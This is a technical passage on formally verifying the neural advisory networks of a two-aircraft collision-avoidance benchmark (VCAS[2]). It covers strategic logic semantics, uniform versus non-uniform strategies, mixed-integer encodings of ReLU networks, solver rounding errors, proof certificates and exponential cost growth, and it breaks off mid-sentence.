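The ownship's pilot cannot ensure safety, because the intruder may climb if the ownship climbs, or descend if the ownship descends. So ⟪own⟫X safe is false. The intruder's pilot cannot prevent safety either, because the ownship could descend if the intruder climbs, or climb if the intruder descends. So ⟦int⟧X safe is true.

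| Formula | Choices, in order | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟦own, int⟧X safe | every action of both | every next state is safe | false |
| ⟪own⟫X safe | some action of the ownship, then every action of the intruder | the ownship's pilot can ensure safety | false |
| ⟦int⟧X safe | every action of the intruder, then some action of the ownship | the intruder's pilot cannot prevent safety | true |
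| ⟪own, int⟫X safe | some action of both | some next state is safe | true |

Each formula in the table implies the ones below it. The implication from the second row to the third is the one that matters for VCAS[2], and it holds for any number of steps. With one step, if ⟪own⟫Xφ is true at q, then the ownship's pilot has an action α that leads to φ against every action of the intruder. Whatever action β the intruder's pilot chooses, α is therefore a reply that leads to φ, so ⟦int⟧Xφ is also true at q.

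For k steps, assume that the implication holds at every state for k − 1 steps. If ⟪own⟫Xᵏφ is true at q, the pilot has an action α that always leads to a state where ⟪own⟫Xᵏ⁻¹φ is true. By assumption, ⟦int⟧Xᵏ⁻¹φ is also true there. Whatever the intruder's pilot does at q, the reply α leads to such a state, so ⟦int⟧Xᵏφ is true at q.

The example with climbing and descending shows that the converse fails. Alur and colleagues disprove it with a game of the same structure, in which two players have two moves each and the proposition is true in two of the four outcomes. They also show that the converse fails because the players act simultaneously. If only one player has a choice at each state, a coalition can enforce an outcome exactly when the others cannot avoid it.

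*Verifying Strategic Abilities in Multi-Agent Systems via First-Order Entailment* (Belardinelli and Malvone, 2020) translates part of ATL into first-order logic, using the order of "there is" and "for all" to represent the order of choices. As printed, its axioms for "next" pick the next state together with the coalition's actions, before the other agents have acted. Taken literally, this requires the coalition to force one particular next state, although it only needs to ensure that whichever state comes next has the right property. An implementation can avoid this problem by introducing the next state last.

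Real collision-avoidance systems narrow the gap by sending coordination messages, which let one pilot respond to a known manoeuvre. ⟦int⟧X safe assumes this order of choice. VCAS[2] omits the messages, so ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe better describes what a pilot can guarantee there. Both formulas treat the other pilot as a possible opponent. Working out what two pilots with their own aims would settle on requires equilibria.

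In VCAS[2] itself, the two formulas cannot differ after a single step. The listed accelerations reach 11.7 ft/s² in either direction, so the possible altitude differences after one second span at most 23.4 ft. The NMAC band is 200 ft wide, so from any one state the aircraft can leave it on at most one side. If they can leave it with the intruder higher, the ownship's pilot does best with the lowest available acceleration whatever the intruder's pilot does, so seeing the intruder's choice first would not help.

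This argument does not hold for more steps. An acceleration also affects the next advisory, which limits the accelerations available after that, so the one that gains the most altitude now may be worse later. By the third step, it may also be possible to leave the band on either side, since the outcomes could spread over about 210 ft if every acceleration on the list were always available.

### What the pilot needs to know

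In bounded ATL*, a strategy for an agent is a function from the agent's local states to sets of permitted actions. In VCAS[2], a pilot's local state holds only the climb rate and the latest advisory, so the pilot's strategy must permit the same actions in any two situations where both are the same.

But the pilot still has to choose one action from the set, and the definition places no such limit on that choice. ⟪own⟫X² safe requires an action now such that, in every state that can follow, the set again contains an action that leads to safety. This second action can differ between those states, even if the pilot's local state is the same in all of them.

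The sets of actions that strategies return do not affect whether ⟪Γ⟫Xᵏφ is true. The strategy that always returns every permitted action offers every choice that any other strategy offers, so if some strategy makes the formula true, this one does too. The formula's truth then depends only on which actions the protocols permit and on a choice that may use the entire global state.

So the definition does assume that the pilot knows more than the pilot actually does. ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe is true if someone could choose the right accelerations given the exact altitude difference, τ, the intruder's climb rate and latest advisory, and the ability to work out what both sets of networks will advise next. The only thing this ideal pilot doesn't know is the intruder's acceleration in the current second.

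Akintunde and colleagues describe their strategies as memoryless, non-uniform and based on incomplete information. Because the strategies are non-uniform, incomplete information restricts them much less than the term suggests. The restriction to memoryless strategies also makes little difference here. *Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) shows that for ATL formulas, agents who can see the whole current state gain nothing by remembering the past, even in systems with infinitely many states.

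### Uniform strategies

A strategy is uniform if the agent takes the same action whenever it has the same information. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2019) explain in *Decidable Model Checking with Uniform Strategies* that uniformity is desirable because real agents can only select actions using the information they have.

The usual labels for the variants come from Schobbens's *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall* (2004). I means perfect information and i imperfect information, while R means perfect recall and r means that an agent remembers only what its current state contains. In ATL with "ir" strategies, agents therefore act on their current local state alone, and their strategies must be uniform. Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga, in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, call this variant arguably the most appropriate for multi-agent systems.

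An encounter with two possible starting states shows how much the choice can matter. Both aircraft are flying level, and the latest advisory to each is "clear of conflict". The intruder's pilot stays level. Suppose that the protocol lets the ownship's pilot accelerate at −3 or +3 ft/s². In one state the intruder is 99 ft above the ownship, and in the other it is 99 ft below. One second later, the altitude difference is:

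| Start | Ownship accelerates at −3 | Ownship accelerates at +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder 99 ft above | 100.5 ft, safe | 97.5 ft, NMAC |
| Intruder 99 ft below | −97.5 ft, NMAC | −100.5 ft, safe |

Under Akintunde and colleagues' definition, ⟪own⟫X safe is true in both states, because each row contains a safe outcome. But the pilot's local state is the same in both, with a climb rate of zero and "clear of conflict". A uniform strategy therefore has to pick one column, and each column contains an NMAC. No uniform strategy works for both states, so under the uniform reading the pilot cannot ensure safety.

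A weaker uniform reading tests each starting state separately. Under this reading, the pilot counts as able to reach safety when the intruder is above, because −3 works from that state, even though the pilot would succeed only by luck. Bulling and Jamroga, in *Alternating Epistemic Mu-Calculus* (2011), rule this out by requiring a single strategy that succeeds from every state the agent cannot tell apart from the real one.

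That stricter requirement depends on which states the pilot considers possible. If these include every global state of VCAS[2], they always include one where the two aircraft have the same altitude and climb rate. No acceleration can move the aircraft 100 ft apart from that state in one second, so ⟪own⟫X safe would be false everywhere. A sensible version would include only states that the system can reach from its initial set.

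The networks receive the altitude difference, so after the first second they can issue different advisories depending on whether the intruder is above or below. From then on, a uniform strategy can treat the two cases differently. The advisory is the modelled pilot's only source of information about the intruder. The uniform reading therefore tests whether the advisories give the pilot enough information, which seems more useful to know about an advisory system. The non-uniform reading tests only whether the advisories permit suitable accelerations.

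In the published experiments, the two readings agree at the first step if the initial states are the only ones the pilot considers possible. Each set of starting altitudes is only 4 ft wide, so if safety can be reached from all of them, it lies in the same direction and the same acceleration works from each. At later steps, the branches may reach states with the same climb rate and advisory but different altitudes, so the two readings may disagree.

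### What a non-uniform answer is still good for

Extra knowledge cannot make a pilot less capable, so if ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe is false for the ideal pilot, it is also false for a pilot who has to rely on advisories. A "false" result from the tool is therefore reliable in this respect, but a "true" result may overstate what the pilot can do.

For ⟦int⟧Xᵏ safe the reverse holds, because here the intruder's pilot is the one treated as all-knowing. If an all-knowing intruder cannot prevent safety, neither can a less informed one, so "true" carries over. But this is a weak assurance, because it only guarantees that the intruder cannot force an NMAC. Two pilots who both climb can still cause one by accident.

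A modeller could also justify the extra knowledge by giving the pilot a traffic display. The pilot's private state could hold the altitude difference, both climb rates and τ, since the existing update rules compute all of them from the old values and the two accelerations. A uniform strategy could then depend on everything except the intruder's latest advisory, which still matters because it determines which accelerations the intruder's pilot may choose.

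Switching VCAS[2] to uniform strategies would take more than a change of definition. When agents have incomplete information, Alur and colleagues require every member of a coalition to be able to observe the propositions in the coalition's goal. The modelled pilot cannot observe "safe", which depends on the altitude difference, so ⟪own⟫X safe would not be well-formed under their rule unless the pilot had something like the traffic display.

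Splitting k steps into single steps also stops working under uniform strategies. Bulling and Jamroga illustrate this with a married man who is drinking in a pub. He plans to finish the drinking session and then go home to his wife, and at the start he knows that this plan will work. But the drinking affects his memory, and after the first step he can no longer rule out that his wife has left him, so he no longer has a plan that he knows will succeed. He can reach his goal in two steps, but he cannot get in one step to a state from which he can knowingly reach it in one more. ⟪Γ⟫X²φ and ⟪Γ⟫X⟪Γ⟫Xφ are therefore different claims. A tool would have to require the same choice in different branches wherever the pilot's local state is the same.

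Model checking also becomes harder. On finite models, checking an ATL formula with perfect information takes time proportional to the size of the model. For uniform strategies without recall, Jamroga and Dix show in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete* that the problem is complete for Δ₂P, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could consult a solver for NP problems. This corrects their earlier result and confirms what Schobbens had suspected. With perfect recall, most versions of the problem are undecidable. The non-uniform definition avoids these difficulties, which is a good practical reason to use it, as long as readers don't take "can" to mean "would know how to".

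### Safe at step k and safe all the way

Both properties that Akintunde and colleagues check, ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe and ⟦int⟧Xᵏ safe, depend only on the state at step k. Suppose the intruder is 110 ft above the ownship and descending at 40 ft/s, the ownship is climbing at 40 ft/s, and the advisories leave both pilots with zero acceleration. After one, two and three seconds, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship is 30, −50 and −130 ft. ⟪own⟫X³ safe is true, although the aircraft cross in altitude and are in the NMAC band at two of the three steps.

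To require safety at each of the three steps, the proposition has to appear inside every "next":

⟪own⟫X(safe ∧ ⟪own⟫X(safe ∧ ⟪own⟫X safe))

Let S₁ = ⟪own⟫X safe and Sₖ = ⟪own⟫X(safe ∧ Sₖ₋₁). Then Sₖ means that the ownship's pilot can keep the aircraft safe at every step from 1 to k. The formula safe ∧ Sₖ also requires the starting state to be safe. Replacing ⟪own⟫ with ⟦int⟧ throughout gives the weaker property that the intruder's pilot cannot prevent a run that is safe at every step.

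Checking each step separately and joining the answers with "and" does not work. Suppose one action leads to a safe state and then an NMAC, and the other leads to an NMAC and then a safe state. The pilot has a way to be safe at step 1 and a way to be safe at step 2, so ⟪own⟫X safe ∧ ⟪own⟫X² safe is true. But no single course of action is safe at both steps, so S₂ is false. Separate checks are enough only for claims about all runs, because if every run is safe at step 1 and every run is safe at step 2, then every run is safe at both.

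Sₖ would be false for most of the published starting positions before the networks had any influence. From the starts around −30, 10 and 50 ft, no acceleration on the list can get the aircraft out of the NMAC band within one second. A more informative property for these encounters is that the pilot can reach safety by some step and then stay safe. For safety from step 3 to step 5, the formula is ⟪own⟫X³(safe ∧ S₂).

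Even Sₖ covers only whole seconds, so the aircraft can briefly dip into the band between two safe steps. In VCAS[2] the accelerations are constant within each second and differ by at most 23.4 ft/s², which limits the depth of a dip to 23.4/8, or about 2.9 ft. Redefining "safe" as more than 103 ft apart would rule out such dips. Crossing the entire band between two steps would take an average closing speed of over 200 ft/s, more than twice the maximum for two aircraft under the original limit of 2500 ft/min each.

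## Turning a strategic question into a mixed-integer program

Akintunde and colleagues check a formula such as ⟪own⟫X² safe by searching for a counterexample, an initial state at which the formula is false. No tool can check the starting altitudes one at a time, because even the interval from 48 to 52 ft contains infinitely many. They negate the formula, add the condition that the state belongs to the initial set, and write the result as a list of constraints. Any assignment of values that satisfies every constraint contains a counterexample, and if no such assignment exists, the formula is true at every initial state.

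For ⟪own⟫X² safe, the search is for a starting state at which the negation, ⟦own⟧X² NMAC, is true.

The constraints form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most uses of MILP also optimise an objective, but here it is enough to check whether the program is feasible, meaning that it has a solution.

### One ReLU in four inequalities

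A ReLU is not linear, but each of its two cases is. Let z be a unit's input and x = max(0, z) its output, and suppose that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A binary variable δ, which can only be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is on. In their 2021 paper on single agents, Akintunde and colleagues use four constraints:

x ≥ 0

x ≥ z

x ≤ uδ

x ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the fourth line becomes x ≤ z. With the second line this gives x = z, and the first line then requires z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the third line becomes x ≤ 0, so x = 0 and the second line requires z ≤ 0. In each case the remaining upper limit on x holds automatically. Using large constants to switch constraints off in this way is called the big-M method.

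For example, a single unit might receive the altitude difference h, between 48 and 52 ft, and compute z = 0.1h − 5, so l = −0.2 and u = 0.2. To check whether its output x can reach 0.1, we add the constraint x ≥ 0.1. With δ = 0 there is no solution, because x must be zero. With δ = 1 we need 0.1h − 5 ≥ 0.1, which holds for any h from 51 to 52 ft. To check 0.3, we add x ≥ 0.3 instead. With δ = 0, x must still be zero, and with δ = 1 it cannot exceed 0.2. The program is therefore infeasible, which proves that the output stays below 0.3 over the whole interval.

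A large network has too many on-off patterns to try one by one, so the solver uses branch and bound. It first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that is quick to solve. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the solver can discard every pattern at once. Otherwise, if some δ has a fractional value in the solution, the solver splits the problem into δ = 0 and δ = 1 and repeats the process on each part.

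### Why the bounds have to be tight

The relaxed problem rules out much less when l and u are loose. In the example, the unit's true output at h = 50 is zero. The relaxed constraints allow any output up to 0.1 when l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, but up to 500 when l = −1000 and u = 1000. With the looser bounds, the solver cannot exclude an output of 0.3 without splitting. In a deep network, the slack in each layer also feeds into the next.

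Tight bounds can also remove binary variables. If h lies between 52 and 56 ft, z lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the unit is always on and the equation x = z replaces all four constraints.

The simplest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which pushes the range of the inputs through the network one operation at a time. It ignores how quantities depend on each other. Suppose h lies between 48 and 52, and two units output h and h − 10. Interval arithmetic puts their difference between 6 and 14, although it is always 10. Akintunde and colleagues therefore use symbolic interval propagation, which keeps a formula in terms of the inputs for as long as possible. Tight bounds also matter for newer tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, still uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks and combines them with tight bounds from its own faster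 method.

### From scores to the next state

A network's last layer gives nine scores, q₁ to q₉. One way to encode the choice of the best advisory is to use nine binary variables, a₁ to a₉, with

a₁ + a₂ + … + a₉ = 1

aᵢ = 1 ⇒ qᵢ ≥ qⱼ, for every i and j

The second line is an indicator constraint, which applies only when its binary variable has the stated value. Major commercial solvers accept these constraints directly, and a modeller can also rewrite them with the big-M method.

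If the previous advisory could be any of the nine, the program must include the constraints of all nine networks and nine more binary variables to select one. The single-agent version of the tool omits any network that the bounds on the previous advisory exclude. At the start of a VCAS[2] encounter, each aircraft needs only f₁, the network for "clear of conflict".

The protocol is another set of cases. Suppose the latest advisory is CL1500, whose target is 25 ft/s, and the pilot's first option is to accelerate at 9.33 ft/s². With a binary variable c for compliance, this option becomes

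c = 1 ⇒ ḣ_own ≥ 25 and ḧ_own = 0

c = 0 ⇒ ḣ_own ≤ 25 and ḧ_own = 9.33

The pilot's second option has the same form with a different acceleration. If the aircraft already complies, both options give zero acceleration, so every state formally has two options. The equations of motion are linear, so they need no cases.

Let Cᵢⱼ(s, s′) stand for all these constraints when the ownship's pilot takes option i and the intruder's pilot takes option j. The states s and s′ satisfy them if those options lead from s to s′.

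A MILP cannot contain strict inequalities, so at the boundaries between cases the encoding allows slightly more behaviour than the system has. If the climb rate is exactly 25 ft/s, both c = 0 and c = 1 satisfy the constraints. If two scores tie, the solver may choose either advisory. The correctness proofs treat the encoding as exact, but these extra solutions can produce a false counterexample. They cannot hide a real one, so a "true" result is still reliable.

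The definition of "safe" avoids this problem, because only its negation, −100 ≤ h ≤ 100, enters the program.

### Choices become binary variables, and "for every" becomes copies

In the coalition operators, "there is an action" becomes a set of binary variables that add up to 1, so the solver picks one action. "For every action" becomes a copy of the next state for each action, and all the copies must satisfy the rest of the formula.

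The two operators differ in the order of these ingredients. In the table, i runs over the joint actions of the coalition Γ and j over those of the other agents.

| | ⟪Γ⟫Xφ at state s | ⟦Γ⟧Xφ at state s |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the next state | one copy sⱼ for each action of the others | one copy sᵢ for each action of Γ |
| Binary variables | one set δᵢ, shared by all the copies | a separate set δᵢⱼ for each copy |
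| Transitions | δᵢ = 1 ⇒ Cᵢⱼ(s, sⱼ) | δᵢⱼ = 1 ⇒ Cᵢⱼ(s, sᵢ) |
| Rest of the formula | φ at every sⱼ | φ at every sᵢ |

For "φ and ψ", the program includes the constraints of both. For "φ or ψ", a binary variable selects which of the two sets applies. A formula about what happens k steps ahead needs no further rules, because it is equivalent to k single steps.

### A complete two-step program

Our example is ⟪own⟫X² safe, where each pilot can accelerate at −3 ft/s² (option 1) or +3 ft/s² (option 2). The encounter starts as in the published experiments, except that the intruder is 78 to 82 ft above. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the advisories allow both pilots both options throughout.

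The negated formula, ⟦own⟧X⟦own⟧X NMAC, requires a copy of the state for every sequence of actions by the ownship's pilot. The subscripts record that sequence, so s₁₂ is the state after −3 and then +3. Since the intruder has only two options, a single binary variable r per copy can represent its reply, with 1 for −3 and 0 for +3. The whole program is:

**Start**

78 ≤ h ≤ 82 at s, with climb rates of −5 and 5, τ = 25, and both advisories "clear of conflict"

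**First second**

r₁ = 1 ⇒ C₁₁(s, s₁), r₁ = 0 ⇒ C₁₂(s, s₁)

r₂ = 1 ⇒ C₂₁(s, s₂), r₂ = 0 ⇒ C₂₂(s, s₂)

**Second second**

r₁₁ = 1 ⇒ C₁₁(s₁, s₁₁), r₁₁ = 0 ⇒ C₁₂(s₁, s₁₁)

r₁₂ = 1 ⇒ C₂₁(s₁, s₁₂), r₁₂ = 0 ⇒ C₂₂(s₁, s₁₂)

r₂₁ = 1 ⇒ C₁₁(s₂, s₂₁), r₂₁ = 0 ⇒ C₁₂(s₂, s₂₁)

r₂₂ = 1 ⇒ C₂₁(s₂, s₂₂), r₂₂ = 0 ⇒ C₂₂(s₂, s₂₂)

**End**

−100 ≤ h ≤ 100 at s₁₁, s₁₂, s₂₁ and s₂₂

One solution starts at h = 79 and sets every r to 1, so the intruder's pilot always accelerates at −3 ft/s²:

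| Ownship's accelerations | Final state | h after 1 s | h after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −3 | s₁₁ | 89 | 99 |
| −3, +3 | s₁₂ | 89 | 96 |
| +3, −3 | s₂₁ | 86 | 90 |
| +3, +3 | s₂₂ | 86 | 87 |

All four final states are in the NMAC band, so the ownship's pilot cannot guarantee safety from 79 ft. The formula is therefore false for this set of starting altitudes. If the interval were 81 to 85 ft instead, the program would have no solution, because two accelerations of −3 would always end at 101 ft or more.

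The program for ⟦int⟧X² safe is almost the same. The formula's negation is ⟪int⟫X⟪int⟫X NMAC, in which the intruder's pilot must choose before the ownship's pilot does. The copies s₁ and s₂ therefore share one reply variable, which amounts to adding the equation r₁ = r₂. The second step adds r₁₁ = r₁₂ and r₂₁ = r₂₂. Extra equations can only remove solutions, which is consistent with ⟪own⟫X² safe implying ⟦int⟧X² safe.

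In the real benchmark, each C also contains the networks. Each new advisory first takes effect in the following step, so the altitude difference at step 1 does not depend on any network output, and a k-step check of "safe" tests only k − 1 rounds of advisories. The published one-step results for VCAS[2] therefore test only the equations of motion and the starting advisories.

### One large program or many small ones

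The program above uses the monolithic encoding, which leaves every choice to the solver. The compositional encoding fixes the choices between actions in advance and creates a separate program for each combination. Here the six reply variables give 64 programs, and the formula is false if any of them has a solution. Each program still contains binary variables for its ReLUs and other case distinctions, but it has fewer constraints, and the programs can run in parallel.

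Fixing the actions also tightens the bounds. Akintunde and colleagues demonstrate this with FrozenLake, a small test problem where an agent crosses a three-by-three grid of slippery ice. When the agent tries to move down, it may slide left or right instead. Nine numbers represent its position, with a 1 for the tile it is on and a 0 for each of the others. The compositional encoding uses a separate program for each of the three outcomes, so the next position is known exactly. The monolithic encoding uses a single program for all three, so three of the nine numbers can range from 0 to 1, and the bounds include impossible positions, such as being on all three tiles at once. Proving safety over eight steps took nearly an hour with the monolithic encoding and about ten seconds with the compositional one.

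The monolithic encoding was usually faster for VerticalCAS with one equipped aircraft, where the bounds stayed tight anyway. For VCAS[2], the faster encoding depended on the starting altitude and the formula.

The verification algorithm is the same for both encodings:

1. Negate the formula and push the negation inwards until it applies only to basic propositions. Add the condition that the state is initial.
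2. Translate the result into one program, or into a set of programs.
3. Give the programs to the solver, stopping at the first one that has a solution.
4. Return "false" if there was a solution and "true" if every program was infeasible.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns "false" exactly when the system does not satisfy the formula. They start from the basic propositions and show, for each operator, that a state satisfies the formula if and only if the program has a solution containing that state. The method is therefore sound (it never returns "true" for a formula that fails) and complete (it never returns "false" for one that holds). In practice, the algorithm can also run out of time before returning either answer.

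The tool, VENMAS, is a Python program that builds the constraints and passes them to Gurobi, a commercial solver. The user supplies the networks, the protocols, the transition functions, a range of initial values for each variable, and a formula. The single-agent version adds several shortcuts to the compositional encoding. It generates programs one at a time and queues them for worker processes (eight by default), so an early counterexample can end the search before most of the programs are generated. It also discards a program without calling the solver if the bounds contradict the goal, for example if the goal requires h to be at least −100 but the bounds put it between −116 and −112.

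The queue works only when the negated formula consists of "in some next state" operators, as it does for claims that every run is safe. The negated strategic formulas for VCAS[2] also contain "for every action", so they need the general rules.

### What a rounding error would look like

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but VENMAS uses double-precision numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. It also uses Gurobi's default tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so Gurobi accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to a millionth.

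In the two-step example, suppose the intruder starts between 80.0000005 and 84 ft above the ownship. If the ownship's pilot chooses an acceleration of −3 twice, h always ends at 100.0000005 ft or more, so ⟪own⟫X² safe is true. But the solver can accept 100.0000005 as satisfying h ≤ 100, and the tool then returns "false".

That error is physically meaningless, but a small error can grow when it changes an advisory. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives a separate tolerance of 10⁻⁵ for integer variables, so the solver may treat δ = 0.0000099999 as zero. Under the constraint x ≤ uδ, a unit that should be off can then output 9.999 if u is a million, or about 0.01 if u is a thousand. If this output reverses the order of two close scores, the solver continues with the wrong advisory, and the altitudes may soon be wrong by many feet. Tight bounds therefore make the results more accurate and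 faster to compute.

A false counterexample is fairly easy to detect. From one starting state, two pilots with two options each can produce at most 4ᵏ runs in k steps, or 1,024 in five. A short script can follow all of them from the reported state and evaluate the formula without a MILP solver.

A single unsafe run is enough to disprove a claim that all runs are safe. Akintunde and colleagues describe a VerticalCAS trace in which the ownship descends at 22.5 ft/s, receives CL1500 three times and accelerates at 8.05 ft/s² each time. If the intruder starts 129 ft below, the equations of motion put it 97.725 ft below after three seconds, which matches the reported value. This is more than 2 ft inside the NMAC band, so the tolerance on that constraint cannot explain the violation. Running the network at each step would confirm that it issues these advisories.

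The annual competition for network verifiers has faced the same problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier rules accepted counterexamples that met the specification only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers recompute its output. If the output misses by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against a tool that proved the property. The recomputed output is also subject to rounding, so the rule makes borderline results reproducible but does not establish whether they are correct.

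A wrong "true" is more dangerous because there is no counterexample to check. It would occur if the solver declared a feasible program infeasible. Gurobi demonstrates how this can happen with a problem that its solver normally solves in 0.03 seconds. Multiplying or dividing the variables by random factors of up to 10⁸ leaves the problem mathematically equivalent, but the solver then stops almost at once and reports that the problem is "infeasible or unbounded". A careful encoding would produce far less extreme coefficients. Tightening the tolerances does not fully remove the risk because, according to Gurobi's support pages, the solver may then treat a binary variable that is almost 1 as 0 if the tolerances are very tight.

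### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can guard against a wrong "true" by producing a proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this for single networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the proof as a tree. Each fork splits a case in two, such as a unit being on or off. Each leaf lists multipliers for the constraints that apply there. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction.

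The two-step example has a small proof of this kind when the intruder starts 81 to 85 ft above. The proof only needs the case where the ownship's pilot chooses −3 twice, because the program requires an NMAC there too. The tree branches on the intruder's first reply and again on the second. If both replies are −3, h rises by 20 ft in two seconds. Adding the constraints "start at 81 or more", "rise by 20" and "end at 100 or less" gives the contradiction 101 ≤ 100. The other three leaves give 104, 110 and 113 in place of 101.

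Checking such a proof takes only simple arithmetic. If rounding caused the verifier to wrongly declare a case impossible, the sum at that leaf fails to give a contradiction, and the user gets a warning. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* notes that the warning is sometimes a false alarm, because the property is true and only the proof is flawed. The proofs can also be very large. A method that always produced short ones would show that NP = coNP, which is an open question.

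The checker also has to be correct. Marabou, a successor to the Reluplex solver, has a built-in checker, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that checkers should meet a higher standard than verifiers and ideally be proved sound. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) reimplements Marabou's checker in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover, and offers several modes that trade reliability against speed. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the result the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

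VENMAS would need the equivalent for mixed-integer programs. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) proposed a certificate format for them, called VIPR. Its proofs may add up inequalities, split cases, and round a bound when every term is a whole number. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 10 of the open-source solver SCIP is the first release that can solve these programs in exact arithmetic, with no tolerances. It can also write VIPR certificates, which a formally verified checker can check.

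A network's stored weights are exact fractions, so SCIP could in principle solve the monolithic program for VCAS[2] exactly. The modeller would have to rewrite the indicator constraints as big-M inequalities and round l and u outwards. The main obstacle is speed. In tests with a two-hour limit, Hojny and colleagues solved 161 benchmark runs in exact mode and 342 in the default mode. They estimate that exact solving is currently about ten times slower. Some VCAS[2] checks already take more than an hour at four steps with Gurobi. The certificates also leave out presolving, the simplification done before the main search, so an error at that stage could go unnoticed.

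Even a complete certificate covers only the program that the solver received. If the Python code that builds the constraints had a bug, such as a wrong sign in the intruder's altitude, the certificate could be a valid proof about the wrong system. Ruling this out requires proofs about the verifier's own code. *TorchLean* (2026) provides such proofs for bound propagation in Lean, a proof assistant, but its full branch-and-bound search is still in progress. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) provides them for one component of a verifier called VeRAPAk, and contrasts this approach with certificates, which validate one query at a time. The rules for the coalition operators are much shorter than either of these programs, so verifying them next would be manageable.

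## How cost grows with steps, choices and agents

The rules for the coalition operators are short, but they generate large programs because each copy of the next state needs its own copies of the state after that, and every copy includes the networks. In the VCAS[2] experiments, Akintunde and colleagues got answers for up to five steps from two of their four starting positions, but for only three steps from the other two.

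### Counting programs and states

To check ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe with two options per pilot, the tool needs two successors for every state, one for each of the ownship's options. If S(k) is the number of successor states in the monolithic encoding, which puts everything into a single program, then

S(0) = 0

S(k) = 2(1 + S(k − 1))

This gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62 successor states for one to five steps, or 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 in general.

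The compositional encoding creates a separate program for each combination of the intruder's replies. After either of the ownship's options, the intruder has two replies, and each can continue in as many ways as there are programs for the remaining steps. The replies to the two options are independent, so the number of programs N(k) is a square:

N(0) = 1

N(k) = (2 × N(k − 1))²

For ⟦int⟧Xᵏ safe, both successors share one choice by the intruder's pilot, so the factor of two moves outside the square:

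M(0) = 1

M(k) = 2 × M(k − 1)²

| Steps k | Programs for ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe | Programs for ⟦int⟧Xᵏ safe | Successor states in each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 × 1)² = 4 | 2 × 1² = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (2 × 4)² = 64 | 2 × 2² = 8 | 6 |
| 3 | (2 × 64)² = 16,384 | 2 × 8² = 128 | 14 |
| 4 | (2 × 16,384)² = 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion | 2 × 128² = 32,768 | 30 |
| 5 | 2⁶², about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2³¹, about 2.1 billion | 62 |

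For ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe, each successor state has one free reply with two possible values, so 30 states give 2³⁰ programs. The size of a single program therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the number of programs grows doubly exponentially. The monolithic encoding represents all these combinations with 30 binary variables, and the solver can often reject many combinations at once.

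The networks add far more binary variables than the replies do. Under the published rules, the single program for ⟪own⟫X⁵ safe has two possible transitions into each successor state, or 124 in total. Each transition needs one network of 315 ReLUs per aircraft, which makes 78,120 ReLUs, and more if the bounds do not determine the previous advisory. Just over half of them belong to the last step, where the new advisories come too late to affect the altitude, so a tool could omit them.

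### More options, more aircraft

If each pilot has b options instead of two, the number of successor states becomes b + b² + … + bᵏ, and the number of programs for ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe is b raised to that sum. The version of VCAS[2] in *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) gives each pilot three options: zero acceleration and two non-zero accelerations. With the encodings described here, this version would require 27 programs for one step, 531,441 for two, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for three.

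The effect of adding a third aircraft depends on whether it opposes the ownship or partners with it. A second opponent would double the number of possible replies, raising the number of three-step programs from 16,384 to about 268 million, but each program would still have 14 successor states. A partner would give the coalition four joint actions at every step, so three steps would require 2⁸⁴ programs with 84 successor states each. In both cases, every transition would also have to include the third aircraft's networks.

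Claims about all runs take much less computation to check than strategic formulas. The negation of ⟦own, int⟧Xᵏ safe requires only one run that ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), so a five-step program needs five successor states, and the compositional encoding creates 4⁵ = 1,024 programs. Strategic formulas take more computation because a counterexample has to include a response to everything the ownship's pilot might do.

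Adding agents is a problem for finite models too. K agents with b actions each have bᴷ joint actions, so the transition table grows exponentially with the number of agents, even if each agent is simple. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, proved that when the number of agents is not fixed, checking ATL formulas is complete for Δ₂P or for Δ₃P, the next class up in the same hierarchy, depending on the type of model.

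### Why no encoding is likely to avoid the growth

A better translation might shrink these programs, but the problem itself is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A standard example of its hardest problems is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, such as

∀x₁ ∃x₂ ((x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂))

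This formula is true if, for every value of x₁, some value of x₂ makes both clauses true. It is true because x₂ can always take the opposite value to x₁. If x₂ must be chosen before x₁, the formula becomes false. The two pilots who must choose between climbing and descending face the same problem, with "climb" as true and "descend" as false.

In their 2021 paper on single agents, Akintunde and colleagues show how to turn any such formula into a verification problem:

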